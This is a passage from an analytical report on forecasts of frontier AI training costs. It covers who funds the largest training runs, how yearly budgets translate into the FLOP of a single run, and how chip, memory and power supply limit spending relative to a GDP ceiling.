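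Through 2025, computing costs more than the company earns, so investors have to cover part of the cost. From 2026, its projected revenue is higher than its computing bill, reaching $140 billion in 2027, although it has other expenses too. For most of this period, the company rents its chips from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others, which buy the equipment and recover the money through rent. The company that trains a model is therefore often not the one that made the original investment.

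The largest single run in Dean's forecast costs much less than the yearly budget. It begins in April 2026, lasts almost a year and uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training takes about 36% of the company's computing power during that time. That share of Dean's spending figures is roughly $15 billion, or about 0.05% of US GDP. The forecast ends in December 2027, before a ceiling of 1% of GDP could limit spending.

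Dean expected Chinese computing power to come together in a single national effort with about 12% of the world's total, while the American companies in his forecast continue to compete. State direction in this case mainly changes how much existing computing power one project can use.

Some later data support Dean's numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had 10% to 15% of it. Dean had projected 18 million for that year and a share of about 9% for the leading company between July 2025 and February 2026.

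Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Dean's work to forecast how many models would exceed the computing thresholds in AI regulations. They projected that the computing power used for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year, an average of the historical 6.3-fold growth in training computation and Dean's 3.4-fold growth, with Dean's rate weighted three times as heavily.

In Dean's published forecast, however, 3.4-fold is the growth rate for the leading company, including its rising share of the world's chips. The rate for the whole world is 2.25-fold. Using that rate with the same weights would lower the average from 4.1-fold to 3.3-fold. Identifying the funder before borrowing a growth rate helps avoid this error, because a single company can expand faster than the whole industry by taking a larger share of it.

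In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) examined about 500 computer systems and found that the hardware cost of the leading ones had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, whose hardware cost about $7 billion. If the trend continues, the leading system will cost about $200 billion in June 2030, plus about $90 billion for buildings and power equipment.

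These amounts buy a system that its owner can use for many training runs, so they are not directly comparable with Cotra's spending ceiling for one run. If the hardware trend continued, the cost of the leading system would pass 1% of US GDP around 2031.

Pilz and colleagues considered the money attainable because companies had already announced investments on a similar scale. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and OpenAI planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on its Stargate project. Pilz and colleagues expected electricity to be the main constraint, since the 2030 system would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Companies could partly avoid this problem by spreading a training run over several sites.

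The data also show that companies have paid for a growing share of computing power. They owned less than 40% of the sample's total in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The sample covers only 10% to 20% of the world's computing power, but companies disclose less than governments, so the real shift may be larger. Governments owned the leading systems until at least 2023, though they used them mainly for science, and the most expensive cost about $600 million each. Ownership of the leading systems has so far moved from governments to companies, whereas Cotra's forecast has company spending first and a state-sized ceiling later.

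Early forecasters also underestimated what companies would pay. In January 2022, Lohn and Musser described a $2 billion training run as "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". Three years later, a private company owned a system that had cost more than three times as much.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three scenarios for the hardware behind the largest training run in 2030:

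- In the conservative scenario it costs $30 billion. Developers finish the systems already under construction, but AI disappoints and they stop building larger ones.
- In the median scenario it costs $200 billion, because investment keeps growing about threefold a year until 2030. Shortages of power and chips then slow the growth to 20% a year.
- In the aggressive scenario it costs $1 trillion. Investors expect AI to earn trillions within a decade, and growth slows to 30% a year after 2030.

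Epoch AI reduced the investment in the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the projected runs together would need an unreasonable amount of electricity. It also asked 13 of its staff for their own forecasts, which roughly agreed with the scenarios it chose.

All three scenarios describe commercial investment, yet the highest budget is 33 times the lowest, whereas Carey's government ceiling was only ten times his company ceiling. Uncertainty about what investors will pay can therefore be larger than the difference between company and government ceilings. The budget in the aggressive scenario is also about three times 1% of US GDP without any government funding, although it would require extraordinary confidence among investors.

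Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that growth in investment, computation and power can continue until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. A government program would depend less on investors, but it would still need to build data centers, so if the government suddenly raised the spending ceiling, it could not turn all the new money into computation immediately. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centers that need more than a gigawatt typically take several years to build, and a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years.

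*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has the most specific funder. It uses OpenAI's computing expenses from 2018 to 2025 and the company's own forecast, as reported in the press, up to 2030. Because this forecast implies slower growth, the paper projects that AI that can complete month-long tasks half of the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The scenario is mainly illustrative, and another company or a government could spend more than OpenAI expects to.

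### Limits and funders compared

Carey's government case and Epoch AI's interactive model tie the spending limit to national or world GDP, and Epoch AI's 2022 projection appears to do so through its reversion dates. Lohn and Musser used GDP only to show that the trend could not last. The 2025 forecasts extrapolate company investment or chip output without a GDP ceiling, so modeling a government funder in them requires changing the growth rates or adding a ceiling.

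| Forecast | What limits spending | Whose money | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, company case | $20 billion, about one company's research budget | One technology company | Trend ends in 2022 or early 2023 |
| Carey, government case | $200 billion, 1% of GDP | US government | Trend ends in 2023 or 2024 |
| Lohn and Musser | Implausible cost, chip supply and the difficulty of managing huge models | No particular funder | Trend breaks by about the start of 2025 |
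| Epoch AI, 2022 projection | Growth slows after 8 to 18 years | Unnamed, but consistent with a government | Largest run passes Cotra's median requirement in 2046 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Investors' response to automation | Investors across the economy | Gives the length of takeoff instead |
| Epoch AI, 2023 interactive model | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output | Anything from a company to a group of states | Median arrival in 2029 |
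| Dean | Chip packaging and memory production | One AI company, its investors and cloud providers | Forecast ends in 2027, before a GDP ceiling would bind |
| Kumar and Manning | No ceiling, 4.1-fold yearly growth in computing power | All AI developers together | Forecast ends in 2028 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Mainly electricity | Companies | $200 billion system in 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 model counts | Power, chips and available capital | Companies and their investors | Growth slows after 2030, or earlier if AI disappoints |
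| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | OpenAI's own spending forecast | OpenAI | AI for month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |

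## What the largest training runs have cost since 2020, and who paid

The most expensive training run with a published cost estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, about 250 times as much as the run for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI trained in 2020. Companies paid for both runs. Most closed models of 2026 (those whose developers keep the trained model to themselves) have no published cost estimate, so a calculation of the spending ceiling has to start from 2025 costs.

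### What the estimates count

Researchers estimate the cost of a training run in two main ways. The rental method multiplies the total chip-hours by the hourly price a cloud company charges per chip. The depreciation method adds the cost of electricity to the value the hardware loses during the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year because better ones come out. At that rate, a run that uses its chips for 100 days costs about 9% of their value, plus energy.

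Rental estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider them too high for the largest models, because developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. Neither method includes the cost of staff, experiments or failed attempts.

Buying the hardware costs much more than either estimate. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI $40 million by the depreciation method, but the machines used to train it cost about $800 million. Someone has to raise that money before training starts, although the hardware keeps most of its value and can be used for other work afterwards.

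### The largest run of each year

The table dates each run by when training took place, which can be months before release.

| Year | Largest run with an estimate | Depreciation and energy | Rental price | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | About $2 million | $4.6 million | OpenAI |
| 2022 | GPT-4 | $40 million | $78 million | OpenAI, using Microsoft's data centers |
| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | $30 million | $191 million | Google, using its own chips |
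| 2024 | GPT-4.5 | No estimate | About $390 million | OpenAI, using Microsoft's data centers |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | $490 million | $490 million | xAI, using its own Colossus system |
| 2026 | None | No estimate | No estimate | |

The $2 million for GPT-3 is derived from Cottier and colleagues, who estimated the hardware cost of the model's whole development at $4 million. Their equivalent estimate for GPT-4 was $90 million, a little over twice the cost of the final run, and the table assumes the same ratio for GPT-3. If costs grew steadily between the two models, the largest run of 2021 would have cost about $9 million.

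The rental prices for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra come from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, as the blog Smart AI Trends (2026) reports them. Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 at rental prices but less by depreciation, because Google designs its own chips and gets them for much less than a customer would pay. Depreciation is therefore the right method for a funder that owns its chips, and a negotiated rental price is right for one that doesn't. Epoch AI's interactive model uses $61 million for 2023, which is between the two estimates for Gemini Ultra.

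For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated ranges for three inputs: 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million. If the inputs vary independently, there is an 80% chance that the true cost was between roughly $200 million and $750 million. This fits the estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) that about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 spending went to the final training runs of all the models it released.

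The $490 million estimate for Grok 4 is uncertain even though both methods produce it, because both start from the same 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI derived largely from vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI also puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that many operations in 246 million hours, the chips would have to run at 57% of their theoretical speed. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% in their own estimates, which are for a version of the chip with slower connections. At 35%, the run would have taken about 400 million hours and cost $800 million at $2 an hour.

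Estimates for other models can be further off. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training compute estimates marked "confident" are accurate to within a factor of 3, those marked "likely" to within a factor of 10, and those marked "speculative" to within a factor of 30. An error in the compute estimate produces a proportional error in any cost calculated from it.

### The missing estimates for 2026

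According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose, for several of their most demanding models, the model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training. Outsiders need these details to estimate training costs.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, may well have required a larger training run than Grok 4. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Estimating the cost also requires the length of the run. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, 100,000 chips would cost $7.2 million a day, and the run would pass $1 billion after 139 days.

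The newest model also does not always come from the largest training run. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that, because of pressure from competitors, OpenAI chose not to spend the extra time and computation. A forecaster who treated GPT-5's final run as the largest of its year would see a fall in spending that was not caused by a shortage of money.

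### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend to models that were among the ten largest at release. Between 2016 and 2023, the cost of a training run, calculated by the depreciation method, grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Calculated from rental prices, it grew 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips, whose cost is harder to estimate, raises the depreciation figure to about 3-fold.

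The latest estimate, from Epoch AI in November 2026, is that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months instead of every 9.5. Epoch AI gives no margin of error, but the rate is consistent with its other figures. Training computation grows fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as it did the year before, so spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

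From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of the runs in the table rose about threefold a year, a rate between the two readings. The trend from Cottier and colleagues implies a cost of around $310 million for the largest run of mid-2025, and Grok 4 cost about 60% more than that.

Growth appears slower if one counts only runs with cost estimates up to 2026. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's cost data in *The price of the frontier* shows the most expensive run up to July 2026 costing about ten times as much as GPT-4. That is a doubling every year since March 2023, but the slowdown may only reflect the missing estimates. If the cost of the largest run kept growing after Grok 4, it would have reached about $1.2 billion by July 2026 at the older rate and $1.7 billion at the newer one.

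### How the forecasts compare

Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was too high by a factor of two if Grok 4 was that year's largest run. Her figure was in 2020 dollars, so the gap is closer to 2.5-fold after adjusting for inflation. At recent growth rates, spending would close a gap of that size in nine months to just over a year. If the $800 million estimate for Grok 4 is right, the gap almost disappears.

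| Forecast | Amount | Largest estimated run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, for the end of 2020 | At least $20 million | $2 million to $5 million | 4 to 10 times too high |
| Superforecasters, for the end of 2024 | $35 million | $390 million | 11 times too low |
| Dario Amodei, for 2024 | Over $1 billion | $390 million | At least 2.6 times too high |
| Cotra, for 2025 | $1 billion | $490 million | 2 times too high |
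| Dario Amodei, for 2025 | Possibly $10 billion | $490 million | 20 times too high |

Cotra's forecasts also covered unreleased models, and a company may have trained a more expensive one without announcing it. The public estimates are therefore closer to a lower bound on the cost of the largest run, so judging the forecasts against them may understate Cotra's accuracy and overstate the superforecasters'.

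Her estimate of the cost in 2020 was further off than her estimate for 2025. She expected the cost to rise 50-fold between those years, but it rose about 250-fold from a lower start. Anyone who now adopts her slower growth rate after 2025, a doubling every two years, is assuming a sharp break from the trend so far. There are no estimates for 2026 yet to show whether that break has begun.

In 2022, the year of the tournament, GPT-4 had probably already cost more than the $35 million that the superforecasters forecast. Near the top of the tournament's range, the forecast for 2030 was only $250 million, and GPT-4.5 probably cost more than that in 2024.

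Forecasts from inside the industry could also be wrong. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model" (Fortune, 2024). He later said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, had cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch AI used this remark to check its own estimate.

### The largest run as a share of GDP

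US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025, so the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4 was 0.0016% of GDP. Spending 1% of GDP would mean $300 billion, which is about 610 times as much, or 9.3 doublings. If the Grok 4 estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, the gap is between 7.7 and 10.8 doublings.

In 2020, GPT-3's training cost was almost 17 doublings below 1% of GDP. The cost of the largest run has gone through a little under half of those doublings in five years, but it is still a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

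The cost of the largest training run would reach the ceiling of 1% of GDP in late 2030 if it grew 3.5-fold a year, and in early 2033 if it grew 2.4-fold a year. If it doubled only every two years from Grok 4 onwards, it would reach the ceiling in 2045. These dates assume that the ceiling rises by 3% a year, as in Cotra's model.

### Who has paid so far

Companies funded every run in the table, but they got the hardware in different ways. Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips it already owned. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 did not cover its computing costs, so investors paid part of the cost of GPT-4.5. Microsoft had financed the data centers.

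Governments also rarely appear in the wider data. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 87 came from companies alone and one came from universities alone.

A government could have afforded any run in the table. Grok 4 cost about a seventh as much as the National Ignition Facility, one of Lohn and Musser's benchmarks. But no government chose to compete while companies were already paying, so we can infer little from these estimates about a government's ceiling. They give only a minimum for a company's ceiling, since the largest run has kept getting more expensive, with no sign of a limit.

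A run a hundred times as expensive as Grok 4 would cost $49 billion, or 0.16% of GDP. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its computing in 2026, and Anthropic's spending reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Such a run would use roughly a whole year's computing budget or more at either company, leaving little or nothing for experiments or serving customers. No company has faced that choice, because training runs so far have taken a much smaller share of the budget.

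Financing the hardware would also be a new problem. Colossus cost about $7 billion, 14 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. At the same ratio, a $49 billion run would need about $700 billion of equipment. A longer run would need less, but someone would still have to finance the equipment in advance. Past runs offer no evidence about whether investors would do so or a government would have to.

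## How to turn a yearly budget into the size of one training run

A funder that spends $100 billion a year on AI may spend only $1 billion to $3 billion of it on its largest training run. The two amounts are easy to confuse because companies announce spending for a whole year, while Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to a single run. This formula converts a yearly budget into FLOP:

run FLOP = yearly budget × hardware share × training share × run share × fraction of a year × FLOP per dollar

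The hardware share is the part of the budget that buys AI servers. The training share is the part of this hardware used for research and training instead of serving users, and the run share is the part of the research and training hardware used for one run. The fraction of a year is the length of the run in years. FLOP per dollar here means the number of operations that a dollar's worth of hardware performs in a year of use.

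### How much of the budget buys AI hardware

In 2024, AI servers accounted for 33% of Amazon's spending, 42% of Google's, 50% of Meta's and 55% of Microsoft's, according to Dean. He expected the shares to rise in 2025, when the four companies together would spend $183 billion, or 57% of an announced $320 billion, on AI servers. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment and other investments.

A project that does only AI would spend a higher share of its budget on hardware. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and $90 billion of buildings and power equipment, which makes the hardware share 69%. A funder that rents its chips can skip the hardware-share step, because the hourly price already covers the building and the electricity.

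### How laboratories divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its 2024 computing budget on research and training. The estimate uses press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion for research that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 7% of that budget.

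Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training, and the rest to serve users. A government project without customers could use nearly all of its computing power for research and training. With the same hardware, it could then train a model with about twice as much computation as a company that reserves half for users.

Dean guesses that training runs took a much larger share in 2024. He assigns them 40% of a leading company's computing power, with 20% for generating training data, 4% for experiments and 33% for serving users. He also counts runs for models the company has not released. However, the runs he describes occupy 100,000 H100 chips for four months and another 100,000 for two and a half months, which is 22%, not 40%, of a year's use of the 250,000 chips he attributes to OpenAI. Epoch AI's division is the safer basis because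 it starts from reported spending, while Dean calls this part of his forecast a best guess.

### The project-to-run ratio

Cotra's project-to-run ratio of 2 to 10 allows for salaries, data, training environments and all the computation for smaller experiments. The range is a forecast rather than a measurement, because in the passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that the ratio "could" fall to this level in the medium term.

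Denain and Wu have since compared research and training budgets with the cost of final runs at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Spending on computation for research and training | Share for final runs of released models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
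| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding that training cost, but not the model's research costs, raises the ratio to about 8.

These ratios understate Cotra's in two ways. They leave out salaries and data, and their denominator is the cost of all final runs, not just the largest. If GPT-4.5 cost $390 million, OpenAI's research and training budget for 2024 was 13 times the cost of that one run. But a year's budget also pays for experiments that help later models, so some of it belongs to other projects.

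The ratio may also be rising, because Epoch AI found that OpenAI had a larger projected research budget in 2025 but a smaller final run. For a frontier company, a ratio of about 10 therefore has more support than one near 2.

A company that follows others might need fewer experiments because it can read their publications, study their models or train on the models' output. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai's ratio, however, is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. A government that started late could save money in the same way until it caught up, but it could not learn from others what works in a run larger than any before.

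The ratio also compares spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a final run that accounts for 10% of the spending performs more than 10% of the operations.

### A $100 billion budget worked through

The example below assumes that the funder buys its first chips this year and has all of them running before training begins. It also assumes a price of $20,000 per H100 equivalent, the lower end of what Dean expected large buyers to pay in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 30% of that. At that rate, one chip performs 9.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ per dollar of hardware.

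| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | | $100 billion |
| Hardware share | 60% | $60 billion, or 3 million H100 equivalents |
| Training share | 50% | $30 billion, or 1.5 million |
| Run share | 30% | $9 billion, or 450,000 |
| Length of the run | 120 days, 33% of a year | As much work as $3 billion of hardware does in a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

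The run uses 30% of the research and training hardware for a third of the year, or 10% of that hardware's yearly capacity, so the ratio of yearly capacity to the run's compute is 10. A forecaster who starts from this ratio should only divide by it, because also applying the run's hardware share and length would count the same reduction twice.

The 30% utilisation is optimistic for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Training after the initial phase is largely reinforcement learning, and Dean expected it to take 60% of training computation in 2026. If this later training takes 60% of the run's time at 10% utilisation, average utilisation falls to 18% and the run shrinks to 8.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

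### Why a run pays only for the time it uses

After 120 days, the funder in the example still owns the 450,000 chips and can use them for another run. If the chips lose 28% of their value per year, the run costs about 10% of $9 billion under the depreciation method, or $0.9 billion, plus electricity. Charging the whole $9 billion to the run would overstate its cost nearly tenfold, and charging the next run the same way would count the chips twice.

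Renting the same chips for 120 days at $2.35 an hour, a contract price from March 2026, would cost $3 billion. The rental price also has to cover the building, electricity and the owner's profit. So comparing the $100 billion budget with Cotra's ceiling for a single run would overstate this run's cost by a factor of 30 to 110.

Hardware bought in earlier years also makes a large difference. A funder that had bought $60 billion of chips every year for a long time would own a stock worth $60 billion ÷ 0.28, or $214 billion. Since chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, this stock would have about 3.6 times the computing power of the latest year's purchase and could train a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the budget had grown by 70% a year, the recent pace at the large cloud companies, the stock would have only 1.7 times the computing power of the latest year's purchase.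 An established company therefore has an advantage over a government with the same yearly budget that starts with no chips.

### Changing the share that goes to one run

The next table keeps the first-year budget at $100 billion and varies only the share of hardware used for the largest run and the length of that run.

| Hardware in the run | Length | H100 equivalents | Size of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
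| 10% of research and training hardware | 120 days | 150,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 30% of research and training hardware | 120 days | 450,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| All research and training hardware | 120 days | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| All hardware | 120 days | 3 million | 9.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| All hardware | One year | 3 million | 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

On the same budget, the largest run is about 60 times the size of the smallest, whereas Carey's two ceilings differ by a factor of ten. A funder with $15 billion could match the $100 billion funder in the worked example by putting all its hardware into one 120-day run.

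This explains most of the difference between the example and Dean's largest run, which uses 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on a yearly computing bill of about $40 billion. His company uses 36% of its chips for almost a year, while the example uses 15% for four months. His company also rents chips that cloud companies bought over several years.

In practice, a funder cannot spend any share of its yearly budget on one training run. Dean thought that OpenAI's chips in 2024 were spread over at least three providers and were too poorly connected to train one model on many more than 100,000 of them. A funder also needs some compute for experiments to test the run's design, and a company would lose revenue if it stopped serving users.

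Hadshar reports that some of the tournament's forecasters believed there was general agreement that experiments longer than a few months are unwise, and thought this might cap the cost of a single run.

### Buying chips closer to production cost

The calculation so far uses the same chip price for every funder. A government might pay less by pressing Nvidia to sell near cost or by having its own industry make comparable chips. The possible saving on a single chip looks very large. TechRadar reports an estimate by Raymond James, an investment firm, that an H100 cost $3,320 to produce, while buyers paid $25,000 to $40,000 when demand peaked. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the selling price of the B200, a newer chip, at $30,000 to $40,000, about five to six times its production cost.

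Those Epoch AI estimates cover the chip, its memory and its packaging, but not the servers and racks around it. Nvidia's accounts give a more cautious figure. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), so customers paid about four times what its products cost to make. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), which would lower that to about three and a half times. Gross margin leaves out the cost of designing the chips, which a funder that replaced Nvidia would have to pay.

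If AI hardware prices fell fourfold, the $100 billion budget in the worked example would buy only 1.8 times as many chips, because 40% of it pays for other things. This assumes that those other costs grow with the number of chips. What used to cost a dollar would then cost 55 cents, with hardware falling from 60 cents to 15 and the other 40 cents unchanged. The gain is worth a little under one year of progress if effective compute per dollar doubles yearly.

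Buying in larger volume does not seem to have earned companies much of a discount. By Dean's estimates for 2024, Microsoft spent $32 billion on AI servers and paid $39,000 per H100 equivalent, while xAI spent $7 billion and paid $37,000. Google paid only $22,000 because it designs its own chips. A company can therefore avoid paying part of Nvidia's margin without government help.

Cotra's 2022 estimate of FLOP per dollar already includes the lower rental prices that large companies pay, so applying that discount again would count it twice.

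### When extra demand raises the price

A rich funder may also pay more per chip, because its own purchases make chips scarcer. Rental prices rose sharply in early 2026. An H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by GMT8 Press (2026). At the higher price, a fixed budget buys 28% fewer chip-hours. Rents for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose 48% in two months, to $4.08 an hour, according to the investor Tunguz (2026).

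SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to demand for Anthropic's models and to new funding for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise at about 30% and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. If so, the largest companies already buy enough compute to move the market. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. At $2.35 an hour per H100 equivalent, Colossus 1 alone would cost $6.2 billion a year. Anthropic may therefore be paying a large premium, but the size of its share of Colossus 2 is unclear.

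Money has not always been enough to obtain computing power. Tunguz quotes OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying that the company was not pursuing some projects "because we don't have enough compute".

### Memory, packaging and power in 2026

The shortage starts with the parts used to make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. A richer funder could therefore outbid phone and computer makers for processor production, but would mostly have to take memory and packaging from other AI developers.

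Chip packaging was the tightest limit until early 2025, and capacity has since grown. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a projection by the market research firm TrendForce that the packaging shortfall at TSMC, the main supplier, would shrink from 20% to 10% during 2026. Memory then became the main limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three large memory suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027.

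Spending on components for AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Part of the extra money now goes to higher prices instead of more chips. For example, Epoch AI notes that Microsoft's $190 billion investment plan for its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion (13%) to cover higher component prices.

Higher memory prices alone would not stop a rich buyer. If memory makes up half of a B200's $6,400 production cost, doubling its price adds $3,200, or about a tenth of what the chip sells for. Limited supply is a more serious problem, because suppliers cannot quickly make more memory. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and production capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. A government that bought chips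 from another maker to avoid Nvidia's margin would have to compete for the same memory.

Electricity can also limit a training run. Dean expected each H100 equivalent to require about 700 watts in 2026, including cooling and other equipment, so the 3 million in the worked example would need 2.1 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) lists power among the limits on new data centers, even though the four largest North American cloud providers plan to invest about $650 billion in 2026. Since large data centers take several years to build, a sudden budget increase cannot remove this limit within a year.

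### How much a richer funder gains when supply is fixed

A tenfold increase in a funder's budget can buy much less than ten times as many chips. Suppose that the supply of new chips cannot grow within a year and that buyers share it in proportion to what they spend. Epoch AI expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. A funder that contributes $100 billion of this gets 10% of the new chips. If it raises its budget to $1 trillion and everyone else still spends $900 billion, it gets 53%. That is only 5.3 times as many chips, because the price of each has nearly doubled.

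In the short term, existing hardware limits the size of a training run, whatever the budget. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Using all of them for 120 days at 30% utilisation would give 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 36 times the run in the worked example.

These limits loosen over several years, partly because buyers can pay for new factories. Customers have reportedly offered to finance production lines for SK Hynix, one of the three memory suppliers. But it becomes very expensive for the leading companies to keep expanding at their usual pace. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total, so its share rose. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, growth at that pace would require investment to more than double every year.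 Investment would start from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and such increases would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Processors may also become scarce. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI would need a large part of the most advanced factories. A forecast with a government-sized spending ceiling therefore also needs a limit on the FLOP that the world's chips can supply each year. The lower of the two limits sets the size of the largest run.

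## How high the ceiling is if one company pays

A company's ceiling depends on how much money it can raise and how much of that it would risk on a single model. Cotra used the balance sheet of a large technology company to estimate how much it could raise. A forecaster can also start from what companies already invest, or from what they could expect to earn if they built transformative AI.

Comparing these methods requires a current figure for US GDP. In the third quarter of 2025, GDP ran at a yearly rate of $31.1 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026) in FRED, a US Federal Reserve database. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives a growth rate of 6.2% a year before adjusting for inflation. If GDP grew at about that rate all year, it is now $33 trillion, and 1% of it is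 $330 billion.

### Cash and borrowing

Cotra added a company's cash to what it could borrow. In passages that Hadshar quotes, she listed Apple with over $100 billion in cash and Facebook and Amazon with over $50 billion each, in addition to Microsoft and Alphabet. She noted that a few executives could commit this money to a project they found lucrative enough.

The market value of these companies was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company was unlikely to borrow much more than its market value, particularly for one risky venture. She thought it was possible to borrow 10% to 50% of that value, or $100 billion to $500 billion.

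The same calculation gives much larger amounts for 2026. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one day after it published its third-quarter results, erasing $500 billion of market value, which implies that about $3.3 trillion remained. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

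The table assumes that Alphabet still has $100 billion in cash and that Anthropic is worth $1 trillion. It also uses both the low and high ends of Cotra's range for the project-to-run ratio.

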